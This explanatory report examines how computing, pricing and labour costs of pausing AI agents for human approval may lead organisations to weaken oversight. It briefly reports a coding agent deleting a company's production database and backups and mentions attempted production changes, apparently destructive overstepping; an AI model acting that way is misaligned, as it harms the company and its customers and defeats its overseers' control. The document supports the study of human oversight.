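# The economic cost of waiting and its effect on human oversight of AI agents

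## What happens when an AI agent stops for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It observes the result of each action and chooses the next step, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to act on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes the language model, which does the planning, from the "harness", the software around it that turns the model's output into real actions. An organisation can use the harness to add an approval gate, a point at which the agent must get permission before it acts.

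Approval gates are common in agent products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual actions while the agent runs. Each of these actions must wait until somebody answers. The question here is whether the economic cost of waiting weakens review by leading organisations to shorten reviews, drop them, or send requests to whoever approves fastest.

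### One request, from stop to restart

Suppose a developer at an online booking company asks a coding agent to let customers store a second phone number. The agent writes the code and tests it on a copy of the data. The last step is to run a command that alters the production database, the live one that customers' bookings depend on.

Mistakes at this step can do severe damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion took a single API call to the company's cloud provider, and the outage lasted 30 hours. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, lists attempted changes to a production database among the company's internal incidents.

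Whether the booking company's agent stops for approval depends on a setting someone chose earlier. On Anthropic's service for running agents, documented in *Permission policies*, developers can let each tool run automatically, make it always ask first, or leave the decision to Anthropic's server, which allows the call, refuses it, or asks a person if it reaches no conclusion. The built-in tools, including the command line, run automatically by default, so the agent stops for approval before acting on the database only if the developer turned that requirement on.

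When the approval gate is on, the session halts before the command runs and emits an event that identifies the blocked action. The developer's software can subscribe to a notification of the halt. The session then waits until someone responds. LangChain's software for building agents saves the state of the run to storage at the same point, so that the run can resume from there later.

The request then goes to a reviewer, who examines it and approves or rejects it. Choosing the reviewer is called routing. A developer working alone has no routing to do, but in a company, rules determine who reviews each request. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) sends each request to the approvers designated in the policy for that tool. The policy could name the on-call database engineer or a teammate who sits nearby and answers quickly, and the software would treat their approvals the same way.

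The approval prompt may give the reviewer little information. Anthropic's example of a prompt from its coding agent, Claude Code, contains a one-line description, the exact command and a few possible answers. To judge a database command properly, the engineer would have to find out which database it will reach, whether a recent backup exists and whether bookings will fail while it runs, none of which is in the command.

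If the engineer approves, the command runs. If the engineer refuses, the agent receives the refusal, with a reason if the engineer gave one, and can look for another way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three options for when the engineer doesn't respond within a set number of minutes: the system can send the notification again, fall back on a safe default, or abandon the task. What counts as safe matters, because refusing an unanswered request delays the work, whereas going ahead treats the reviewer's absence as approval.

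The pause is the whole time between the agent's request and its resumption, and most of it may have nothing to do with reviewing:

pause = time before anyone looks + time spent examining + time to restart

Only the time the reviewer spends examining the request can catch an error. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) uses 30 minutes as a reference wait for approvals that people handle in their own time, based on data about email replies and code review. If the engineer spends three of those minutes examining the command, the company could remove up to nine-tenths of the pause without shortening the review, while eliminating the review would save only a tenth. When requests queue, however, part of the wait is time spent reviewing other people's requests. Reid and colleagues therefore list the age of the queue and the time a reviewer spends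 on a request as separate things to track.

A long pause can also make the approval out of date. LangChain advises developers to check external state again after a long wait, before making the change. Another engineer may have altered the same table in the meantime, so that the approval no longer matches the current state of the database.

### Before, during and after the action

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Approval gates are the mechanism that makes waiting unavoidable. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts a distinction from Baum and Laux that explains why. A human *in* the loop has to contribute before the process can yield any output, so the process must wait for them. A human *on*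 the loop stands outside the process and can correct or override its output, but it can run without them.

When an action requires approval, the agent can't take it until a reviewer responds. Not every action has to require approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, also describes escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely and halt it only at signs of risk, such as an irreversible operation. In the *Agent-First Tool API* design, the agent works on other tasks while the blocked action waits. This helps only if there are other tasks. The database command comes at the end of the job, so the agent may have nothing else to do until the reviewer responds.

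A person can watch an agent work and interrupt it when necessary, without making it wait for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that as Claude Code users gain experience, they let more sessions run without manual approval but also interrupt more often, in around 9 per cent of the agent's turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervisory strategy, which is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many harmful actions users noticed in time. Watching is also a poor defence against fast actions, such as a deletion that takes nine seconds.

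Inspecting an agent's work afterwards usually involves no wait, unless the agent's next step depends on the result of the inspection. A person reads the logs or samples finished work, and corrects what can still be corrected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a longer-term version, in which overseers use what they find to redesign or retrain the system. Those changes would help prevent similar damage in future, but would not undo damage the agent had already done.

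*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a compromise between approval and inspection called a soft gate, in which the agent proceeds and the user gets a notice and can undo the action. A soft gate protects the user only to the extent that the action can be undone. The guide puts sending an email in this tier, as recoverable, while Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Much of the case for fewer gates depends on sorting actions by reversibility, and how to sort them is evidently less settled than it sounds.

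The point at which a person checks an agent's work also determines which errors they can find. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a command. "Add a column for a second phone number" is a sensible plan even if the command that follows names the wrong database. An organisation that checks plans or logs instead of individual commands gets rid of pauses, but it also changes which errors it can stop.

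### Who pays, who decides, who reviews and who suffers

A pause uses computing capacity, because the server must either hold the agent's KV cache (the stored intermediate results that let a language model continue a text without processing it again) in memory that other work could use, or discard it and redo the processing later. It also takes the reviewer's labour, including the effort of switching away from another job and back. Finally, it delays the agent's work and anything that depends on it. The cost of delay is what is lost for each extra minute the work waits, which is close to nothing for a report due next week but a great deal for a repair during an outage.

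Different parties bear these costs. At the booking company, the delay affects the product team, which has a launch date to meet. The operator of the processors, probably an outside provider, bears the cost of the lost capacity at first and may pass it on in its prices.

The person who reviews an agent's actions may not be the one who sets the review rule. In Claude Code, developers can write personal permission rules, teams can share a common set, and administrators can impose settings that nobody below them can override. Law can also set part of the rule, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

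The reviewer is the on-call engineer, who may have no stake in the launch. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the person who oversees a system may not be the person who uses it.

The last group is the people harmed by a missed error. If a company's bookings vanish, the company suffers, and so do its customers, who had no say in the rule and may not know that an agent was involved. The outside loss is the part of the harm that falls on people other than the organisation running the agent. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, records harm to both the company and its customers.

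How these roles are combined matters more than any single role. A developer working alone at a terminal loses time to the wait, sets the approval rule and does the reviewing, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as a blurred line between user and overseer. The Claude Code prompt offers "Yes, and don't ask again" directly below "Yes", so the developer can end the wait and remove the approval step with one keystroke. For shell commands, the resulting rule carries over to later sessions in the same project. Where an administrator sets the rule and an engineer from another team reviews, an impatient developer can't remove the step this way and would have to persuade a manager or get the routing changed. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of separation, so that no reviewer benefits from the output under review.

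Lighter review can be a sound decision. Few people would defend a 30-minute wait for approval before an agent corrects a spelling mistake. But when the party that decides how much to review saves the cost of waiting and another party bears the losses from mistakes, the first has reason to cut review further than the two would choose together.

### The claim in four links

The argument that waiting undermines oversight is a chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

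1. Waiting is costly. Measurements of computing, labour and delay can establish this. It fails for an agent with plenty of other work to do, or for a task whose result nobody needs before morning.
2. The cost falls on someone who can weaken review. This is a matter of who controls the settings, the staffing and the routing. It fails where the people under time pressure have no influence over any of them.
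3. That person does weaken it. Weakening can mean less time per request, a broader rule about what needs no approval, a quicker approver, or no gate at all. To trace any of these to waiting, a researcher has to compare similar requests under different costs of delay.
4. More errors then get through. The measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful or faulty requests that review stops. Ordinary records cannot supply it, because an error that nobody noticed looks like a correct approval. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend planting known errors among the requests, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) specifies that such test actions be blocked before they take effect.

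The cost of waiting can reduce human review without making oversight less effective. A company tired of waiting might let a model or program decide on an agent's requests in place of a person, and this could catch more errors. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's automated check stopped far more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Hasty reviews may well miss errors, but evidence of that doesn't show whether the cost of waiting made the reviewers hasty.

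### Other reasons for weak review

Rubber-stamping, the approval of requests without examining them, has well-known causes that are unrelated to the cost of waiting and could affect even a reviewer under no time pressure. Reid and colleagues name automation bias, in which reviewers trust the machine's output too much and stop forming their own view, and decision fatigue, in which repeated requests reduce scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex. Mitchell and colleagues add the loss of skill, because people who no longer do the work themselves become worse at judging it.

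*Counting the Bandages* (2026) mathematically models a worker who checks AI output for defects. In the model, a worker who trusts the AI too much spends no more time checking than a well-calibrated one, and typically less, and misses at least as many errors. A reviewer whose manager wants the job finished would leave the same record of short reviews and missed defects.

Approval rates are even weaker evidence, because people should approve most of a good agent's requests. In the customer-service tasks that Choi and Joshi used to build their test requests, a simulated customer, which doesn't get tired and faces no deadlines, approved 93 to 96 per cent of the actions that needed approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of proposed plans. Both kinds of request make the agent wait, so the cost of waiting alone cannot easily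 explain the difference. Habit might explain it, as might the fact that a plan gives people more to disagree with.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists both frequent requests and time pressure as things that degrade review. They occur together in a busy office, but their effects should differ. If habit or fatigue is the cause, a reviewer's catch rate should fall as prompts accumulate, even when nobody is in a hurry. The cost of waiting should instead shorten reviews when the queue grows or a deadline approaches, even for the first request of the day.

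## What a paused agent costs in computing

A language model does no computation while its agent waits for approval, so almost all of the computing cost of a pause comes from storing or rebuilding the KV cache. This is the easiest cost of waiting to measure. It is small for a typical request and mostly stops growing after the first few minutes.

### What the KV cache holds

Language models process text as tokens, pieces that average about four characters in English. For each token, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses whenever it produces further text. The KV cache stores these intermediate results. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that a later request can reuse them only if it begins with exactly the same text.

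Agents depend heavily on the cache, because the model retains nothing else between requests. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, the software resends the full history at every step, including the instructions, every earlier message and the result of every command. An engineer's approval goes at the end of that history, so the cache remains usable. If the cache is gone, the server must process the whole history again before it can produce a word.

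In Llama-3.1-70B, the open model that Choi and Joshi used for their measurements, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token. The model has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 pairs of keys and values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers. Their typical paused request contained 8,400 tokens and took up 2.75 GB. The four-GPU server in the tests had room for 680,768 tokens, or about 81 such requests if it held nothing for agents that were still working.

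A coding agent's history can be much longer. At 200,000 tokens, the same model's cache would take up about 65 GB, and three paused sessions would fill 88 per cent of the space. More sessions would fit with a model that has a more compact cache.

### Store it, move it or discard it

The server can keep the cache in the GPU's memory, which lets the agent restart almost at once, but active requests can't use that space. It can also copy the cache to the machine's ordinary memory and copy it back when the approval arrives, or discard the cache and process the history again.

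Choi and Joshi compare these options by how much GPU time each one takes away from other work:

cost = holding cost per second × seconds waited + one-time cost of resuming

They express the cost in GPU-seconds, where one GPU-second is one GPU working for one second. Their measurements on four Nvidia H100 GPUs give the following values for the typical request. The last column applies the rule to a half-hour wait.

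| What happens to the cache | Holding cost per second | Cost of resuming | Cost of a 30-minute pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in GPU memory | 0.0176 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Moves to ordinary memory, with room to spare | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Discarded and recomputed | 0 | 1.91 | 1.91 |

The holding cost is the request's share of the server's cache space, multiplied by the four GPUs. Choi and Joshi count only the 3,000 tokens specific to one agent, because the other 5,400 are shared instructions that the server can store once for all agents. Recomputing takes 0.479 seconds of processing on four GPUs.

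The break-even wait is the cost of resuming divided by the holding cost per second. Moving the cache to ordinary memory becomes cheaper than leaving it on the GPU after 0.02 / 0.0176, or about 1.1 seconds. Discarding it becomes cheaper than leaving it there after 1.91 / 0.0176, or about 109 seconds. Across the three types of GPU that Choi and Joshi tested, the break-even wait for discarding ranged from 43.5 to 112 seconds.

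So if an approval takes even two minutes, the operator should take the cache off the GPU, and after that the cost hardly depends on how long the reviewer takes. Recomputing the cache takes 1.91 GPU-seconds whether the answer comes after three minutes or three hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about a sixth of a cent, compared with 2.6 cents for holding the same cache on the GPU for half an hour.

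### What pauses do to a busy server

The cost rule treats GPU memory as valuable, which is true only if other requests need it. To measure how paused agents affect a busy server, Choi and Joshi kept one saturated with 48 clients that sent one request after another, and added up to 72 paused agents. They modified vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, so that it could not discard the paused agents' caches. When 72 paused agents occupied 89 per cent of the cache space, the server completed 41 per cent fewer requests.

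Unmodified vLLM lost almost no output, because it discarded most of the paused agents' caches to make room. But when the agents resumed, they waited 687 to 705 milliseconds for the first piece of new text, compared with 66 to 75 milliseconds when the cache was still in place.

These two penalties are alternatives, so an operator never has to accept both. The 41 per cent loss comes from insisting on GPU storage when the server is full. The tenfold slowdown amounts to about six-tenths of a second, and Choi and Joshi point out that even a full second is only 0.06 per cent of a 30-minute wait. When they halved the background load from 3 requests per second to 1.5, unmodified vLLM kept nearly all the paused caches, so an operator loses almost nothing by pausing an agent on a quiet server.

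Keeping paused agents in ordinary memory appears to cost almost nothing until the memory fills up. Little's law, a standard result about queues, can be used to estimate when that happens: the average number of paused agents equals the rate at which agents pause multiplied by their average wait. In Choi and Joshi's simulations, ordinary memory had space for 425 paused agents. If the average wait is 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the memory fills once more than 425 / 1,800, or about 0.24, agents pause per second, which is about 850 an hour.

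Above this critical rate, every cache in ordinary memory takes a place that another paused agent could use. Choi and Joshi therefore add a holding cost:

holding cost per second = (rate of new pauses − critical rate) × cost of recomputing / number of places

They discard a cache once this cost has added up to what the cache would save by avoiding recomputation. That takes about 30 minutes at twice the critical rate and about 15 minutes at three times the critical rate.

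Faster approvals have some value to the operator. If reviewers halved the average wait, the same memory could serve twice as many pauses before it filled. But each faster approval saves at most the computation needed to rebuild the paused agent's cache, which is under two GPU-seconds for these requests.

### A policy for long waits

If the time a request has already waited doesn't help predict when the answer will come, using a timer to discard its cache only creates extra work. But if some reviewers answer within a minute and others take an hour, a request that has waited 30 minutes is probably in the slow group, so it makes sense to discard its cache. Choi and Joshi test both policies on a sample of waits and use whichever takes fewer computing resources. In their tests, the timer was the better policy when more than 39 per cent of approvals arrived before the 109-second break-even point.

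In tests on a live server at twice the critical rate, the resulting system completed 23 to 51 per cent more active requests than vLLM, depending on the pattern of waits and on whether vLLM had ordinary memory available. Even 380 GB of ordinary memory did little for vLLM's paused agents. Fewer than one in a hundred still had a cache when they resumed, because vLLM discards the least recently used caches first, and an agent's cache goes unused while it waits for a person.

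The policy also completed 22 to 29 per cent more requests than MORI and 41 to 52 per cent more than Continuum, two research systems for running agents. Both mainly deal with the short pauses, typically a second or two, while an agent runs a tool. Continuum keeps a cache for a period based on the predicted length of the pause. MORI ranks agents by how idle they have recently been, and this ranking becomes uninformative during long waits. When Choi and Joshi calculated MORI's idleness score for pauses of half an hour, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles shrank from 0.359 to 0.018, so almost every paused agent looked equally idle.

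When quick and slow approvals were mixed, the new policy retained fewer caches than MORI (17.6 per cent against 21.9 per cent) but completed more requests per second (1.07 against 0.83). The benefit went to other users of the server, not to the paused agents, whose median time to restart was 628 milliseconds, the same as with unmodified vLLM.

A server could manage its memory better if it knew when a pause was about to end. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess*, get that warning from the tools themselves. While an agent waits for a program to compile, for instance, their software counts the finished files so that the server can have the cache ready in time. This shortened the slowest restarts (those at the 90th percentile) by about a fifth. But they list a command that waits for human feedback among the cases where there is no progress to measure. An approval system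 could perhaps give the server some notice by signaling when a reviewer opens a request.

The measurements of memory and restart times are the most reliable part of Choi and Joshi's study, and the gains from the policy are less certain. They drew the waits from three statistical distributions, each with an average of 30 minutes, rather than from real reviewers, and they took all the measurements on one model family. MORI's developers have released no code, so Choi and Joshi rebuilt its policy, and the public version of Continuum lacks the component that predicts how long a pause will last. Choi and Joshi also have no data on how often real services exceed the critical rate, and a service that never fills its ordinary memory would have little use for the timer.

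### How providers turn the cost into a price

Most companies that run agents rent access to a model. The provider charges them by the token rather than by GPU time, with separate rates for writing text to the cache and reading it back.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* reference lists the price of a cache write as 1.25 times the ordinary input price for a five-minute lifetime, or twice the input price for an hour. A cache read normally costs a tenth of the input price, but it costs a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Each read restarts the cache's lifetime at no extra charge.

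Anthropic measures a cache's lifetime from the start of the request that wrote or read it, so the time the model spends composing its response counts. If an agent takes four minutes to work out a database command and then asks for approval, the reviewer has about one minute to respond before the cache expires.

OpenAI allows more time. On GPT-5.6 and later models, a customer who pays the same 1.25 times the input price can reuse cached text at the lower reading price for at least 30 minutes, or for at least 12 hours at 2.5 times the input price. If OpenAI discards the cache sooner, it still charges the lower price and bears the cost of processing the text again.

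The cache's lifetime can also depend on how the customer pays. According to Anthropic, Claude Code requests a one-hour cache for the main conversation within a subscription's included usage. For developers who pay by the token, the default is five minutes, though they can choose an hour. With these defaults, the cache would expire during a 20-minute wait for approval if the developer pays by the token, but not if the work falls within a subscription's included usage.

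According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the company's hosted agent service charges separately for running time, but not while a session waits for confirmation. The main way a wait can add to the bill is therefore through cache expiry.

### How long caches last, and what it costs to keep them

In July 2026, Khailo (2026) tested how long four providers kept text in their caches for *Keeping the Cache Warm Pays*. Khailo sent each provider a text of 40,000 or 100,000 tokens, waited, sent it again and checked whether at least 90 per cent of it came from the cache. Some tests extended the wait to 40 minutes.

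Anthropic's caches kept exactly to their five-minute limit, with all of them available after five minutes and none after six. DeepSeek's model, which Khailo reached through an outside host, still had a cache in only 4 of 48 tests after ten minutes. About half of OpenAI's caches were left after 15 to 20 minutes, and none after 30. Google's caches showed no clear point of expiry. With the longer text, 8 of 12 were available after one minute and 9 of 12 after ten. Khailo attributes this to requests reaching different machines, only some of which held the cache.

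The OpenAI result describes terms that no longer apply to its newer models, which now guarantee 30 minutes. Anthropic's default is still five.

Customers can prevent expiry by sending the same text again before time runs out and asking for almost no output. This practice, called a keepalive, pays the low reading price and restarts the clock. Khailo works out how long it remains worthwhile. Let *r* be the price of reading from the cache and *w* the price of processing the text again after expiry, both as multiples of the ordinary input price. If the pause lasts *I* minutes and the software resends the text every *τ* minutes, then:

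- keeping the cache alive costs (*I*/*τ* + 1) × *r* per input token, where the extra 1 is the read when the agent resumes
- letting it expire costs *w*
- the two are equal when *I* = *τ* × (*w*/*r* − 1)

For an Anthropic model with the standard discount, resending a text every four minutes to keep it in the cache costs less than letting it expire and caching it again if the pause is shorter than 4 × (1.25/0.1 − 1) = 46 minutes. With resending every 30 seconds, which Khailo describes as the common practice, the limit is less than six minutes. On the model Khailo tested, keeping a 100,000-token text in the cache cost about $0.45 an hour at the four-minute interval and $3.60 at 30 seconds.

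For a 30-minute pause with the same amount of text, Khailo measured these costs:

| Provider | Letting the cache expire | Resending every 4 minutes | Resending every 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.333 | $0.214 | $1.334 |
| OpenAI | $0.104 | $0.085 | $0.042 |
| DeepSeek | $0.022 | $0.108 | $0.070 |

The $1.334 is the cost when the interval is longer than the cache's lifetime. Each resend then arrives after the cache has expired, so the customer pays the full price of writing it four times instead of once. At DeepSeek, processing the text again was so cheap that a keepalive could not save money, but it did save time, as it did at the other two. On Anthropic's model, for example, the delay before the first new text fell from 2.9 seconds to 1.5.

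All these amounts are small. For a half-hour approval at Anthropic, the most that good cache management saved was 12 cents.

Price changes since then have extended the time for which keepalives save money. Using Khailo's formula and Anthropic's current list prices, sending a keepalive every four minutes breaks even at 96 minutes on Opus 5.5 and at more than three hours on Fable 5.2.

### Will providers charge for storage time?

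Khailo argues that cheap keepalives cannot last. A customer who resends a text pays for one read, but the provider's memory stays occupied for the whole interval. Providers discard the least recently used caches, and a keepalive makes an idle cache look recently used. If all customers sent keepalives, providers could no longer tell which caches to discard, and everyone's caches would expire sooner. Khailo expects providers to respond with caps on lifetimes, quotas, paid tiers for longer storage and, eventually, hourly charges for each token kept in memory.

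The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's 12-hour option is a paid tier of the kind Khailo describes, but Anthropic has made keepalives cheaper. Reading a million tokens from the cache costs $1 on Claude Fable 5 and $0.20 on Fable 5.2. Neither company charges by the hour for a cache.

Google charges for storing caches that customers create explicitly. The price is $4.50 per million tokens per hour on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a cheaper model, it is $0.50 until the end of 2026 and $1.00 from January 2027.

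Under this kind of pricing, the bill rises with every minute a reviewer takes. Storing 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.90 an hour, or 1.5 cents a minute. Reading them from the cache costs $0.04, while processing them again would cost $0.40, so after 24 minutes the storage has cost more than the $0.36 it can save. A customer who expects a longer wait can do without the cache, and then the bill doesn't depend on how long the reviewer takes.

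### What it costs to resume a long session

Suppose the booking company's agent has a history of 200,000 tokens, roughly 150,000 words, when it asks to change the production database. The agent uses a model that costs $5 per million input tokens, with Anthropic's standard cache rates.

If the engineer answers while the cache is live, the company pays a tenth of the input price to read it back:

200,000 × $0.50 per million = $0.10

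If the cache has expired, the model processes the whole history and writes it to a new five-minute cache:

200,000 × $6.25 per million = $1.25

The late answer costs an extra $1.15. Claude Opus 5 still has these prices, but several leading models have different ones. The table below uses Anthropic's listed prices for its own models and OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, come from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. All the figures are for the shortest available cache lifetime and exclude the cost of new text.

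| Model | Input price per million tokens | Resuming from a live cache | Resuming after expiry | Cache lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.10 | $1.25 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.04 | $1.00 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.04 | $2.00 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $0.20 | $2.50 | at least 30 minutes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.08 | $2.00 | at least 30 minutes |
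| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.02 | $0.50 | at least 30 minutes |

Longer histories can cost disproportionately more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, input and cache prices double for the whole request if it exceeds 272,000 tokens. Resuming a 300,000-token session after its cache expires would therefore cost $7.50.

The price of resuming a paused agent rises once, when the cache expires, and then stays the same. On Fable 5.2, the company pays $0.04 to resume the agent after four minutes, but $2.00 after six minutes or the next morning. An expired cache makes resuming 12.5 times as expensive on Opus 5 and 50 times as expensive on Fable 5.2. The increase is larger on Fable 5.2 mainly because reading from a live cache has become so cheap.

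A price that jumps can affect the quality of review differently from one that rises steadily, because it creates a different incentive. A reviewer who needs six minutes could save the company $1.96 by finishing before the cache expires, but one who needs 20 minutes has no reason to hurry, since the cache will expire either way and the remaining minutes add no computing cost. Any pressure from computing costs therefore falls on reviews that could just about fit within the cache's lifetime. Those reviews are already short, because the limit is five minutes and starts while the agent is still composing its request.

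Anthropic says Claude Code's usage summary shows whether the main conversation's cache is still live. Developers can add the same information to the status line. None of these sources measured whether people approve faster when they can see this information.

### From one request to thousands

Few companies would rush a change to a production database to save $1.96, but the cost grows with the number of approvals. Suppose a company has 200 developers using Fable 5.2, and each has ten approvals a day that take longer than the five-minute cache lasts, all in sessions of 200,000 tokens. The extra cost is 2,000 × $1.96 = $3,920 a day, or about $980,000 over 250 working days. These assumptions are deliberately high. Sessions start short and grow, so the average history would probably be well under 200,000 tokens, and the cost would be proportionally lower.

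The company could avoid most of this cost without changing the reviews. If the agent writes each token once, writing the full 200,000 tokens to a one-hour cache costs $3.20, compared with $2.00 for a five-minute cache. The extra $1.20 is less than the $1.96 that a single late approval costs near the end of a session. So one approval that takes between five minutes and an hour can justify the one-hour cache, and any further ones in the same session add to the saving.

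Whether the company makes that change depends on who notices the bill and what they think caused it. The account's token charges combine the cost of expired caches with the cost of ordinary work. A manager who traces the extra cost to expired caches can change a setting, but one who sees only that sessions with many approvals are expensive might remove some of the approvals or switch to a more permissive mode. In Claude Code, switching to such a mode normally leaves the cache intact, so it adds no computing cost.

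## What the delay costs the people waiting

An approval takes some of the reviewer's time and may delay people who need the agent's result. The computing cost mostly stops growing once the cache expires, but the cost of delaying people can keep growing for as long as they wait.

cost of a pause = reviewer's minutes × reviewer's pay per minute + minutes waited × cost of delay + cost of resuming the session

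The cost of delay varies the most, because it depends on what else the people waiting can do.

### How much of a session is idle

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a day of records from a coding agent in commercial use, covering 35,037 sessions. The model and its tools were working for only 20 per cent of the median session's total lifetime, and for less than half of the lifetime in 70 per cent of sessions. Most idle intervals lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted hours.

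Agents spent the other 80 per cent of the time idle, waiting for approvals, another agent's result or the user's next instruction, or sitting in sessions left open overnight. Chang and colleagues don't divide the idle time among these causes, so we can't treat the 80 per cent as time lost to approvals. An agent that works for two hours and then sits in an open session for eight hours while its user sleeps also executes for 20 per cent of its lifetime, without delaying anyone.

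Reading and replying probably account for a good deal of the idle time. In the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) examines, users objected to the agent's response after about 46 per cent of prompts. Agents stopped to ask for clarification much less often than earlier research had found. A developer has to read code before objecting to it, so agents would still wait for people even if a company removed every approval gate.

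Idle time of all kinds adds to the computing bill. The service that Chang and colleagues studied kept caches for five minutes, and 59.4 per cent of sessions lost their cache at least once. They estimate that, at Claude Opus 4.6 prices, rebuilding those caches made up 31.5 per cent of the total cost of the sessions.

### How quickly people answer

*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of response times, drawn from 1.42 million tasks over two weeks on a platform for general-purpose agents. When a user's message led to the next model request, that request started a median of 17 seconds after the previous one, compared with 8 seconds when the agent continued by itself. One in ten of the intervals involving a user lasted more than 309 seconds. Within a session, consecutive user tasks started a median of 82 seconds apart, but one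 gap in a hundred exceeded eight hours.

These intervals include the time the agent spent working, so they overstate how long people took to reply. They also cover messages of every kind, and approving a command may be quicker than writing a new instruction.

People who are already talking to an agent answer faster than people who receive a request from elsewhere. Choi and Joshi based their 30-minute reference wait on research in which replies to email took tens of minutes and reviews of code changes written by AI agents could take hours. An on-call engineer would presumably answer an urgent alert sooner than an email. Even so, a developer who approves their own agent's actions will often take a minute or two, while a separate reviewer could easily take half an hour. The separation of roles that Mitchell and colleagues recommend would stop impatient developers from approving their own requests,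 but it would probably also make them wait longer.

### When a late result matters

Most companies can tolerate some delay. Of the 20 deployments that *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examines in detail, only five need responses in real time. Seven involve human review with relaxed timing, five run in the background and three mix these patterns. Some collect requests and process them hourly or overnight. The main exceptions are systems such as voice agents, which must keep up with a conversation.

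People in the study judged agents against the time a person would need for the same job. An agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. People may tolerate delays less as their companies get used to agents. A team that plans its day around five-minute results will notice a 30-minute wait, even if the same work used to take days.

When software starts a task, there may be nobody waiting for the result. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, automatic triggers started 36 per cent of tasks. But many of these tasks recur, typically every five or six minutes. If each run needed the result of the one before, a 30-minute wait for approval would delay about five more runs.

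### The reviewer's time

At $60 an hour, each minute of a reviewer's time costs $1. The examination can be short. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes trials of CowPilot, a tool that lets a person and an agent share a task in a web browser. People spent only 14 to 24 seconds intervening, but they had to watch the agent the whole time, and they were neutral on whether this was faster than working alone.

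An approval gate frees people from watching an agent, but each request interrupts their other work. Suppose a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, and the reviewer needs five minutes to get back into their own work after a two-minute review. The request then costs $7, including $5 for the interruption. Halving the review time would save only $1. Handling five such requests in one sitting would save $20, because the reviewer would lose the five minutes once instead of five times, but the earliest requests would have to wait for the later ones. The reviewer therefore has a reason to let requests collect, even though the people waiting want immediate answers.

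### Does reviewing only exceptions raise productivity?

A company can save reviewers' time by sending them fewer requests. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), a Stanford study of 51 successful AI deployments at 41 organisations, found a median productivity gain of 71 per cent where the AI handled at least 80 per cent of the work alone and people reviewed only exceptions or a sample. The median gain was 30 per cent where people approved every output.

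Pereira and colleagues caution that the gap partly reflects the choice of tasks. Companies tend to use exceptions-only review for high-volume work with recoverable errors, and full approval for regulated or high-stakes work. The study's figures for individual business functions suggest that this could explain most of the gap:

| Function | Typical form of review | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Exceptions only | 90% |
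| Customer support | Exceptions only | 71% |
| Claims processing | Exceptions only | 50% |
| Field service | Every output | 80% |
| Clinical documentation | Every output | 66% |

The three functions with exceptions-only review average 70 per cent, and the two with full approval average 73 per cent. The low median for full approval must therefore come largely from other kinds of work. No function appears under both forms of review, so the table can't show what would happen if a company changed the review but not the task.

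The result also depends on how Pereira and colleagues sort the cases. They also define a "high automation" group, in which the AI does more than 80 per cent of the work and people review only exceptions or final outputs. This nearly matches the definition of the exceptions-only group, but the median gain is 40 per cent in the high automation group and 71 per cent in the exceptions-only group. A separate group of ten "agentic" deployments, which complete tasks without human intervention, also has a median gain of 71 per cent. Moving a few cases between groups this small can change the median considerably.

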